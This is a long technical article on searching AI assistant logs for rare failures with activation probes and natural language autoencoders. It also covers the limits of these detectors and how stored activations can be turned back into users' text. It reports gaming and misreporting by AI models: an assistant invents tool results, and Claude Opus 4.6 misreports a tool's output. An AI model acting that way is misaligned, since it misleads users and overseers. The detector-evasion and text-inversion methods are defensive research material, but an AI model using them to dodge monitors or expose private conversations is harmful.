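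The test set contained 1,559 malicious and 1,060 harmless inputs, some of them images. The malicious text came from public collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections, and the harmless text consisted of questions, general instructions and hotel reviews. Azov and colleagues compared three ways of tuning the detector. The shared version used the same number of neighbours, relative range of layers, degree of compression and threshold for every model, with one set of values for text and another for images. The threshold-only version reset just the threshold for each model, and the fully calibrated version chose every setting separately for each model. They chose thresholds that missed as few attacks as possible while flagging no more than 0.1% of harmless inputs in a validation set.

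Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attacks caught, FP is the number of harmless inputs flagged, and FN is the number of attacks missed. A perfect detector scores 1. The brackets in the table give the false positive rate, then the share of attacks missed.

| Model and input | Shared settings | Threshold only | Fully calibrated |
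|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, text | 0.78 | 0.86 (4.3%, 22.5%) | 0.85 (6.0%, 23.2%) |
| Gemma-3, images | 0.71 | 0.71 (0%, 45.5%) | 0.83 (0%, 29.3%) |
| Gemma-4, text | 0.62 | 0.79 (2.3%, 33.3%) | – |
| Gemma-4, images | 0.68 | 0.98 (0.7%, 3.6%) | – |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.73 | 0.73 (0.5%, 42.1%) | 0.79 (0.5%, 34.3%) |
| Phi-3.5, images | 0.50 | 0.99 (0%, 2.5%) | 0.96 (10.7%, 0%) |
| SmolVLM2, text | 0.68 | 0.32 (2.0%, 80.6%) | 0.57 (0.2%, 60.1%) |
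| SmolVLM2, images | 0.43 | 0.37 (0.2%, 77.2%) | 0.44 (0%, 71.8%) |

The detector often exceeded the 0.1% limit on the test set. With Phi-3.5 on text, it flagged 3 of 600 harmless inputs (0.5%). That count is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.5%. But chance can't explain the 6.0% of harmless text flagged with Gemma-3, or the 10.7% of harmless images flagged with Phi-3.5. For SmolVLM2 on text, no threshold met the limit even in validation when the other settings were shared.

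The text result probably arose because 14,042 of the 14,292 harmless texts in the validation set were exam questions. With Gemma-3, the false positive rates on the three sources of test text were 11% for general instructions, 7% for reading questions and zero for hotel reviews. A provider could therefore learn little about a particular group of customers from an overall rate.

Finding no false positives among 460 harmless images is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8%. In the invented service, that rate would produce 80,000 false positives a day.

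The results from changing only the threshold support setting it by a budget rather than reusing a score from another model. For Phi-3.5 on images, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.68 raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.99 without changing the ranking. The same step raised Gemma-4's F1 on images from 0.68 to 0.98. Gemma-3's F1 on images rose only when the layers and the degree of compression changed as well.

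Azov and colleagues also re-ran an earlier detector, RCS-KCD, on the same data. The detector first trains a small network to separate harmless and malicious activations, then uses the contrastive score described earlier, with *k* set to 40. They trained it three times for each model and averaged the results.

| Model | F1, RCS-KCD | F1, Azov and colleagues | False positives on text, RCS-KCD | False positives on text, Azov and colleagues |
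|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 32% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-3 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 4% | 6% |
| SmolVLM2 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 7% | 0.2% |

RCS-KCD had the better F1 on Phi-3.5, but it flagged almost a third of harmless text, which would make it useless for searching logs. Its results also depended heavily on the random starting point. On text with Gemma-3, the three runs scored 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32. These figures come from the paper that introduced the rival method, so somebody else might get better results from RCS-KCD, although the paper used the same data and the same rule for choosing thresholds for both methods.

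F1 also depends on how common attacks are, and more than half of this test set was malicious. If the fully calibrated Phi-3.5 detector had the same error rates on the invented service's traffic as on text, it would flag 66 of the day's recurrences along with about 50,000 false positives. Its F1 would fall from 0.79 to 0.003.

The experiment also differs from a search of one provider's logs in other ways. Its models are far smaller than most deployed assistants, and its detector had about 65,000 labelled examples to compare against, while a provider might have 10 failures. The detector looked for hostile inputs, whereas the invented failure occurs in the model's reply to an innocent customer. Public attack collections often use recognisable templates, which may make attacks easier to find than ordinary misbehaviour. The results are useful mainly as a warning that a false positive limit chosen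 on one kind of harmless text may not hold on another.

### When real traffic differs from the test data

Kramár and colleagues deliberately tested their Gemini probes against this kind of change. They trained the probes partly on traffic from one Google product, set the threshold using non-coding prompts from another, and then tested on coding prompts. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of these ordinary prompts, 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations on the subject.

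The share of attacks the probe missed varied even more. It missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26.3% of attacks that built up over several turns, and 42.5% of the short attacks after Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote them as stories. Similarly, the provider of the invented service will probably see a higher false positive rate among conversations with failed tool calls than in random traffic, and lower recall for kinds of failure that aren't in the query set.

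They chose a threshold by minimising a weighted error in which false positives on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as missed attacks, so one percentage point of false positives was as bad as ten points of missed attacks. Even a weighting that looks very strict can be far too lenient when the failure is as rare as it is in the invented service. There, one percentage point of false positives is 100,000 harmless conversations, and ten points of missed attacks is 10 recurrences. The provider would be accepting up to 10,000 extra false positives to find one more recurrence.

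Other evidence suggests that a change of subject can be enough to break a detector. *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*, from Zenity Labs, a company that sells security for AI agents, describes a test with 500 questions about medicine, law and security. The researchers had a model begin a subtly harmful answer and then continue on its own. A probe on the activations at that point predicted whether the model would carry on or correct itself.

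Always guessing that the model would correct itself was right about 76% of the time, and the probe did only about five percentage points better. The same activations almost perfectly predicted which of the three subjects the question was about, with an AUROC of 0.999. A probe trained on one subject and tested on another had no predictive value in five of the six combinations.

Zenity Labs also tried a direction built by subtracting a normal model's average activation from that of a deliberately misaligned one. It separated the two models perfectly on held-out examples, but its score didn't change when the researchers forced the normal model to begin a harmful answer to the same kinds of questions. The direction apparently captured differences between the models rather than misbehavior. The same problem can affect any query whose failures and counterexamples come from different model versions.

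They conclude that a detector works only on data similar enough to the examples it was built from, and that it needs examples from the agent it will monitor. The company benefits commercially from that conclusion, and 500 artificial examples are weak evidence for it. But the conclusion fits the Gemini results and is a good reason to include several tools in the query set.

Zenity Labs' earlier post *Looking Inside* describes a stricter test for the problem. The researchers trained a probe for malicious prompts on 17 public datasets and tested it on an eighteenth, repeating this with each dataset held out once. Accuracy was much lower than when they split each dataset between training and testing. Testing the invented failure on a held-out tool follows the same principle.

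They also compared two thresholds on activations from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Kind of input | Flagged at the lower threshold | Flagged at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Directly harmful requests | 69.7% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 71.2% | 59.5% |
| Injections hidden in emails, code or tables | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Injections in an agent's tool results | 99.2% | 91.5% |
| Harmless business requests | 6.8% | 3.7% |

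The higher threshold nearly halved the false positives but lowered recall for every kind of attack, by 5 to 14 percentage points. If the provider sees only overall recall, it may not notice that one kind of failure has almost disappeared from the results. Even the higher threshold would flag 370,000 conversations a day in the invented service.

A threshold set on held-out data can still produce more false alarms than intended when applied to new tasks. In the AgentDojo experiment, Gao set thresholds on one group of tasks, aiming for a false alarm rate of at most 10%. On a different group, the rate was 18.7% when the monitor used activations alone and 20.0% when it also used features of the text. The test included only 75 tasks with harmless attempts, but a gap that large would be very unlikely if the two groups were alike.

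Changes in batch size and numerical precision are smaller disturbances that matter mainly near the threshold. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) varied both while running the same probes on three models. The verdict changed in 0.12% to 0.15% of cases when the probes read the same tokens, and in 12.9% when the model had written different tokens. Replay always uses the logged tokens, so the lower figure applies. That could still be over 10,000 conversations a day, as many as a 0.1% threshold flags in total. The real number is probably lower, because a verdict changes only when the score is close to the threshold, and a strict threshold has few conversations near it. With a budget of 1,000, these changes would mostly swap a few conversations at the bottom of the list.

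Spelling mistakes can also affect a probe. According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), a typo shifts the activation strongly at the mistyped token, but the shift fades quickly over the tokens that follow. This is one reason to search the assistant's words rather than the customer's.

A model's representations can change when it is retrained or attacked. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found that a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts flagged 15.12% after one model update, although AUROC barely changed.

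### Adding a second filter

None of these experiments came close to demonstrating a false positive rate of 8 in a million. A more realistic plan is to use activation search to produce a long list, then shorten it with a more accurate method before people read it.

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. The probe cleared prompts that scored below the lower threshold and flagged those above the upper one, and a language model classified the rest. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified about 8% of the prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty was large.

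Because this failure is so rare, the provider would probably want a second check on even the highest-scoring conversations. Suppose the search flags 80 recurrences and 10,000 harmless conversations, and a language model then reads all of them. If it keeps 90% of the recurrences and 1% of the harmless conversations, reviewers get 72 real cases and 100 false ones. Precision rises from 0.8% to 42%, and the reviewers' reading time falls from about 500 hours to less than nine.

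The second filter's 1% error rate is probably optimistic, because the harmless conversations that get through the first filter will tend to be the confusing ones. The provider should therefore measure that rate on conversations the search has already flagged, not on random traffic. At 5%, there would be 500 false cases and precision would be 13%, which is still manageable. The provider can also set a looser first threshold than it would if the results went straight to human reviewers, since the second filter can't catch a recurrence that the first one missed.

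## Checking the matches and estimating what was missed

With the second filter, reviewers might receive 172 conversations from one day of the invented service's logs, 72 of them real failures. The provider uses the reviewers' labels to decide which customers to contact and to improve the next search. It still has to estimate how many recurrences never reached the reviewers.

### The review loop

Reviewers start with the highest-ranked conversation and work down. For each one, they find the claim in the best-matching window, check whether the log contains a tool result that arrived before the claim, and apply the written definition. A second reviewer decides the unclear cases.

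When reviewers reject a match, they should note why. A conversation in which the shipping database actually returned a result shares the documented case's topic but not its failure. If 60 of the 100 false matches are like this, the query is still partly matching on the topic of parcels. If most are instead guesses that the assistant labelled as guesses, the query is closer to matching the right behaviour and needs more labelled guesses as counterexamples.

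The provider then adds the confirmed failures to the query set and the rejected matches to the counterexamples, and searches again. If it discarded the activations during replay, it would have to replay the logs for every new round. It could instead keep the windows from the 100,000 best-matching conversations, which take up about 164 GB, and search the full logs again only at the end.

Repeating the search can narrow it to one variety of the failure. In the earlier three-entry example, suppose the query set has one billing failure, (4, 1, 0), and one travel failure, (0, 1, 4), each with a matched counterexample. Subtracting the average counterexample from the average failure gives (0, 1, 0), which is nonzero only in the entry for the failure. If the first round adds 40 more billing failures without counterexamples, the difference becomes roughly (1.9, 1, −1.9). A harmless billing conversation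 then scores 7.6 and a travel failure −6.6, so the next round would return mostly billing conversations. Adding a matched counterexample with every confirmed failure prevents this.

The search can also drift towards a different behaviour. Suppose the database reports that a parcel is in transit, and the assistant tells the customer that it will arrive on Thursday. The assistant's claim is overconfident, but the database did return a result, so the case falls outside the definition of the failure. If a reviewer accepts it by mistake, the next search will rank similar cases higher, and reviewers who have just seen several will find them more normal. The count of "failures" would keep rising, and reviewers could mistake this for success.

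To detect both problems, the provider can keep some confirmed failures from each tool out of the query set and check their ranks after every round. The search has probably narrowed if only the blood-test failures fall in rank, and probably drifted if all of them do. Reviewers should also relabel a few early cases without seeing the original labels. If overconfident delivery dates matter, the provider should give them their own definition and query.

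### Turning activations into descriptions

A reviewer may still want to know what a matching activation represents. A recent tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), turns an activation into a short English description and then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed it at Anthropic and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

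An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token, and the software puts the activation in the placeholder's position. The verbaliser then writes a description. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, reads the description and outputs a vector. Training tries to minimise the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*:

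error = |*h* − *ĥ*|²

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of *h* from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model's activations would represent at the end of each one. Training both models on these guesses typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor was trained on the same descriptions. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

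The researchers used an NLA to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. They took five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted the language names in the NLA's descriptions. The language the model would switch to appeared repeatedly, well before the switch, while other foreign languages were almost absent. In the Russian transcript, "Russian" appeared before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

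Counting words within known failures is different from searching logs for new ones, but a provider could also count words in a set of matches to see what they have in common.

They also applied the NLA to the case in which Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. Both the NLA's descriptions and the traced computation indicated that the model relied on an answer it had worked out in advance. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that every case study in the original paper had support from some independent method.

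### Invented details

NLA training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which rate 64% of claims about themes as plausible, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. The false claims are usually related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

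The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models are less accurate. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check each claim in a description against the text that produced the activation. It also tested whether a model could answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, from the description alone.

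| Model | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% |

Descriptions can therefore be useful even when most of their claims have no support in the text. In one example, the text gave the real name of a singer called Jonn Hart. The description was right that the text was about somebody's real name, but it gave several wrong names. Some of the unsupported claims might also accurately describe the model's internal processing, which this test couldn't check.

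Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because those claims are more likely to be true. A good reconstruction score is much weaker evidence that a description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA that began its training with deliberately false descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible.

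Better training may make the descriptions more accurate. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training stage that used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. This improved accuracy substantially with little loss elsewhere, but applying the same pressure throughout training made the descriptions vague.

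### Asking why two conversations matched

Suppose a conversation about a hotel booking ranks just below the parcel case. An NLA can suggest what the two matching windows have in common, but it can't reliably show whether the failure occurred.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this kind of limit on about 190 real chatbot conversations. For each one, a language model judge ranked a true account against false accounts with one or two altered claims. A score of 0% means the judge did no better than it would with evidence from a different conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. Judges that read NLA descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, while judges that read the transcript scored 92% to 100%. The descriptions worked much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. So for the hotel booking,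 the reviewer should check the log to see whether a tool result arrived.

Descriptions may still show whether the model represented its output as made up. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that required a broken tool, and kept the cases in which it made up a fact or status without admitting it, which is very close to the invented failure. Some descriptions of these passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the information as fake. Such phrases became more common as they averaged activations over wider windows, until the windows extended beyond the made-up passage. But the results varied greatly between training runs, and the test included only fabrications, so it doesn't show how often honest reports would produce similar phrases.

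The provider could describe the best window from each of 200 matches and from each of 200 honest tool reports, then compare the words in the two sets of descriptions. If "fake" and "placeholder" are much more common among the matches, the search is probably detecting something about invention. If only "delivery" is more common, it is probably detecting a topic.

Another option is to have an NLA describe the query direction, *F* − *C*, itself. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations for single words in the pattern "king − man + woman". The NLA descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time at the most informative position, and almost never named the subtracted word. It is unclear whether this would work for averages taken from whole conversations.

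For a more direct test, the provider can insert a matching tool result before the assistant's claim in the hotel conversation, then replay the conversation and score it again. If the score falls sharply, the match depended on the missing result. If it hardly changes, the two conversations probably matched for some other reason.

These checks are practical for a short list. An NLA generates about 500 tokens per activation, so describing one window from each of 1,000 matches takes 500,000 tokens. Describing all of a day's billion windows would take 25 times as many tokens as the service handles in a day. The provider would also need an NLA trained for layer 40 of its own model. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage of NLA training took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, which would cost about $2,300 at the advertised price used earlier.

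### When to stop

Legal and medical researchers also have to decide when to stop reading down a list of documents ranked by software. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains why it is seriously flawed to estimate the total number of relevant documents from a random sample and stop once reviewers have found that many. In the invented service, a random sample of 700,000 conversations should contain seven failures. If it contained only three, reviewers would estimate a total of 43 and stop before finding half of the failures. A sample with 12 would give an estimate of 171, which is more than exist, so reviewers would never reach it.

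*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) suggests stopping when there is enough evidence to make the decision at hand, and *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also considers the costs involved. This makes sense for deciding whether to fix the assistant, since 20 confirmed failures might be enough. It is less helpful for notifying customers, because every missed failure could mean that an affected customer is never told.

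For the invented service, a reasonable rule would be to stop after two consecutive rounds in which reviewers read 200 new conversations and confirm at most one new failure. At that point, finding each extra failure takes at least 10 hours of reading. The rule should also require the search to keep finding held-out failures from all four tools. The provider should write the rule down before the first round, so that nobody stops early because the total looks reassuring. Meeting the rule shows only that this search has stopped producing new cases.

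### Estimating what the search missed

Reviewers can check for missed failures by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. As when confirming a false positive rate, if *n* conversations contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. If reviewers find no failures in 3,000 conversations, the limit is 0.1%, or 10,000 failures among 10 million conversations. That is too high to be useful when the whole day contains only 100 failures. To lower the limit to 20 missed failures, reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million conversations, which would take 75,000 hours.

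Estimating recall precisely is harder still. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) says a simple random sample must contain roughly 385 relevant documents to estimate recall within about five percentage points. To find that many, the invented service would need to sample 38.5 million conversations, almost four days of traffic. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with faulty code, where direct sampling on a limited budget found no failures for most of the models and tasks.

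A language model could grade a much larger sample, but its mistakes would swamp such a rare failure. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects for these mistakes by combining many model grades with a few human labels. The share that a model flags is

flagged = (failure rate × recall) + ((1 − failure rate) × false positive rate)

With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the model would flag 0.1009% of conversations. If the provider wrongly believed the false positive rate was 0.11%, its corrected estimate of the failure rate would be negative. It is safer to use the model to select candidates and have people confirm them.

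The provider can plant known failures in the logs and count how many the search returns. It should make them by forcing calls to time out, preferably with tools and languages outside the query set, and pass them through the same logging and replay as real traffic. If the search finds 40 of 50 planted cases, its recall on them is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. If it has also found 80 real failures, the total number of real failures would be between 89 and 121.

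That range assumes real failures are as easy to find as planted ones. They may be harder to find, because the people who make the planted cases can only include kinds of failure they have thought of. Planted cases are therefore better evidence that a search works poorly than that it works well. Including a few among the cases reviewers check would also show how many failures the reviewers overlook.

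**Score bands.** Failures tend to cluster, and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this to estimate rare error rates by sampling more heavily where failures are likely. In a log search, the natural place to look is just below the threshold. Suppose reviewers have already dealt with the top 10,000 conversations. A language model then grades samples from three lower bands, and people confirm what it flags:

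| Rank | Conversations | Sampled | Failures confirmed | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 90,000 | 45,000 | 6 | 12 |
| 100,001 to 1 million | 900,000 | 180,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Below 1 million | 9 million | 90,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each estimate is the number of confirmed failures multiplied by the band's size and divided by the sample's size. The estimates add up to 17, or about 19 if the language model catches only 90% of failures. The sample covers 3% of the day's traffic, and at a false positive rate of 1%, people would have to read about 3,150 conversations.

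The method is least informative about the lowest band, where finding no failures in 90,000 sampled conversations is still compatible with up to 300 among all 9 million. Failures that look nothing like the query would end up in this band, and activation search is most likely to miss them.

**Capture-recapture.** Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches. Suppose activation search finds 80 failures, a text classifier finds 60 in the same logs, and 48 are on both lists. Activation search found 48 of the classifier's 60, which suggests a recall of 80%. The estimated total is

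80 × 60 / 48 = 100

Together the methods found 92 different failures, so they missed about eight. If the methods are independent, chance alone makes the estimated total uncertain by about eight in either direction.

Independence is a strong assumption. If both methods easily find parcel failures and miss most blood-test failures, their lists will overlap more, and the search will look more complete than it is. With 56 shared failures instead of 48, the estimate falls to 86. The two lists together now contain 84 different failures, so only about two seem to be missing, although the real number is 16. If the methods tend to find different failures, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. An overlap of 40 would give an estimate of 120.

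Two activation queries built from the same 10 examples would be a poor pair. Pairing an activation query with a text classifier is better, and pairing it with user complaints may be better still, though few customers will notice an invented delivery date. Neither comparison can account for conversations missing from the logs.

With three or more methods, the provider can use Chao's estimator. It takes the number of different failures found, *D*, the number that only one method found, *f*₁, and the number that exactly two found, *f*₂:

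estimated total = *D* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

If the methods find 90 failures, 20 of them once and 25 twice, the estimated total is 98. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) found that the estimator worked well in simulated document reviews. But such estimators don't directly suit a review that keeps learning from its own finds, so the paper introduces a new way of sampling documents. Rounds of the provider's loop can't be counted as separate methods, because each round learns from earlier finds.

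### What an incident report can claim

The provider should report which dates and model versions it searched, which conversations it couldn't search, and how it defined the failure. In the capture-recapture example, it could report that it confirmed 92 cases in one day's logs, and that the total was probably about 100 if the two methods miss cases independently. It should add that the total could be higher if the methods tend to miss the same cases.

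The company couldn't say that only 92 conversations were affected. It also couldn't tell other customers that their conversations were fine, because it couldn't identify the remaining cases. If the failures included invented blood-test results, warning everyone whose conversation contained a failed tool call might be better, even though the warning would reach many unaffected people and miss affected people for whom the assistant never called a tool.

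If a search finds nothing, the provider can report that it found no other cases, ideally along with the search's recall on planted cases. The result doesn't show that the incident was isolated. The first pass of one Anthropic scan left out relevant transcripts. After widening the scan, Anthropic reported finding "no other cases of similar or worse severity", which accurately describes what the search found and allows for the possibility of milder incidents.

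Claims about what a model believed need even more care. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) presented its findings in July as the company's current understanding. At the time, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. The provider of the invented service can establish from its logs that the assistant reported a result it never received, but a few NLA descriptions containing the word "fake" would not be enough to say that it lied.

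## Privacy limits on keeping and searching activations

The provider's reviewers have to read customers' conversations, including some about blood tests, to confirm matches. Searching without keeping any text would be much better for privacy. Ho's 2024 proposal to search from flagged inputs was meant to make this possible, even for business customers whose conversations developers can't read. Developers would store vectors instead of text and treat a complaint about one reply as a warning about replies with similar vectors.

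The proposal relies on the vectors not revealing the text, which Ho didn't test. It also leaves reviewers without the log, so they could count close matches but couldn't confirm any of them.

### Recovering text from embeddings

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known attack on text embeddings. The attacker guesses the text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the target embedding and revises the guess, up to 50 times. They must be able to run the embedding model but don't need its weights. For one open model, the attack recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. For an OpenAI model, it recovered 61% of 32-token web passages but 8% of passages about 81 tokens long.

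The attack also recovered 89% of patients' full names (which were fake) from 32-token extracts of clinical notes. It reconstructed only 26% of the extracts exactly, so an imperfect reconstruction can still identify somebody.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reproduced the main results but found that the attack is sensitive to text length. A version trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 5% of 32-token passages exactly.

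Newer commercial embedding models are vulnerable too. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the same kind of attack on embeddings of about 8.8 million web passages. Training took less than three days on five GPUs. They tested the attack on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five revisions. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring differences in capitalization. Health prompts often follow stock patterns, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, so the higher figure may not apply to medical records.

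*Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) cites later attacks that need less access because they work with a substitute embedding model or a few leaked pairs of texts and vectors.

### Recovering text from activations

Activations can be even more revealing, because a log may hold one for every token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, under mild assumptions about training, two different prompts almost certainly never produce the same activation at the last token. In principle, that one activation therefore identifies the whole prompt. They left open how to recover the prompt from it efficiently, but described a method for someone who has the model's weights and the activations at every token of one layer:

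1. Run possible first tokens through the model until one reproduces the first stored activation.
2. Keep that token, and try possible second tokens after it until one reproduces the second activation.
3. Continue to the end of the text.

The method uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On low-precision versions of two larger models, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average before finding the right token.

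Słowikowski and Majewski (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026) used a slower variant of this search. Dong, Meng and colleagues (*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2025) attacked activations from middle layers and also trained a model to translate activations into text without access to the original model's weights. Zhao, He and colleagues (*Rep2Text*, 2025) tried to recover a passage from the activation at its last token alone.

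| Study | What the attacker has | Texts tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Weights, and activations at every token | 100 prompts of 20 tokens, GPT-2 | All recovered exactly |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | Weights, and last-layer activations at every token | 200 prompts of 10 tokens, GPT-2 | 97.5% recovered exactly |
| Dong and colleagues | Weights, and middle-layer activations at every token | A medical prompt of 4,112 tokens, Llama-3-8B | Token F1 of 87 |
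| Dong and colleagues | No weights, but activations for about 9,500 other texts | Long mental-health questions, Llama-3.3-70B | Token F1 of 91 |
| Zhao and colleagues | One activation per passage, and activations for 640,000 other texts | 1,000 passages of 16 tokens, four models | About half the words |

Token F1 is the F1 score for individual tokens, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers, like the invented model, so neither depth nor size seems to offer much protection. The attack without weights did worse on coding prompts, where its best token F1 was only 60, probably because those prompts were less like the texts in its training data.

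Słowikowski and Majewski found that their method's errors were mostly on common function words, which tend to be the least private, and that it recovered words with more content almost perfectly. The method could also detect its own mistakes, because a wrong token produces activations that don't match the stored ones.

Reading a whole log this way would be slow, which gives some protection. The search by Nikolaou and colleagues took an average of about nine minutes for a ten-token prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. At that speed, a 2,000-token conversation would take about 30 hours on one GPU. That would discourage someone from reading 10 million conversations, but not from reading one person's medical questions. Trained translators avoid the token-by-token search.

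The provider has the model's weights, so its staff could recover text from activations at every token. An intruder who stole only the activations would find this harder but might still be able to do it.

### Pooling, compression and noise

The invented provider could store activations averaged over windows of 10 tokens, but no published study seems to have measured how much text such averages reveal. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) describes the closest test, in which vectors were averaged in groups of four tokens and noise was added. An attack then recovered no meaningful wording. The noise may have provided most of the protection, though, because averaging alone doesn't protect text embeddings, many of which are averages over tokens.

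Keeping only the assistant's windows wouldn't reliably keep the customer's words out either, since each activation can draw on everything before it.

A single vector reveals less of the wording of a long text than of a short one. When Zhao and colleagues increased the text length from 16 tokens to 128 or 256 with one small model, their word-overlap score fell from 0.46 to 0.30, but their score for preserving the topic stayed at 0.68 or above, where 1 is perfect. Someone with a single activation from a long conversation might therefore be unable to recover the customer's exact words but still learn that they asked about a blood test. On clinical summaries, the method's output kept some of the medical context but could contain false details, including an implausible body mass index.

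Compressing activations doesn't necessarily protect privacy. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits, so a 10-token window takes about 170 bits. A 64-byte code for that window has 512 bits, enough to hold the exact text three times, though the code may not contain it. A single 64-byte code for a 2,000-token conversation is safer because it is far too small to hold the full text, but it could still hold the topic or perhaps a name.

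*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* found that storing embeddings at lower precision reduced text recovery without much harm to search. By contrast, Dong and colleagues ran the model itself at 4-bit precision, which barely affected their attack. Neither test used product quantisation codes for activations.

Adding noise to the stored vectors is another option. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original level and reduced search quality by only 2%. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) argues, however, that an effective search can tolerate only minimal noise. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) instead moves embeddings into a different vector space. This cut one measure of recovered wording to 16–30% of its original level and reduced retrieval accuracy by about 1%. An attacker who trained on the transformed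 vectors might recover more of the wording.

These search tests used ordinary documents, where topic matters most. In the earlier three-entry example, a failure differs from a harmless conversation by 1, while a billing conversation differs from one on another topic by 4. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would hide many failures but leave the topic easy to read, when the provider wants to find failures and hide topics. Ho listed how much noise such a method can tolerate as an open question, and it still seems to be open for rare failures.

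### Features that people can read

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features pose a more obvious privacy problem because many have readable labels. A tool that lets staff search for replies that express empathy could also let them search for conversations about pregnancy or debt, without recovering any of the text.

Apparently no one has measured how much text an attacker could recover from SAE features. The nearest evidence comes from an image classifier. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) kept the largest 5% of the classifier's activations at one layer and trained a network to rebuild the image from them. The rebuilt images scored 0.435 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers kept only the positions of those activations, the score was still 0.428. Random positions gave 0.142.

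The result suggests that a bare list of active features could reveal a lot, although these were not SAE features. It also shows that a weak test can mislead, since an attack that used only the classifier, without any example images, scored 0.059 on the positions and would have made them look safe.

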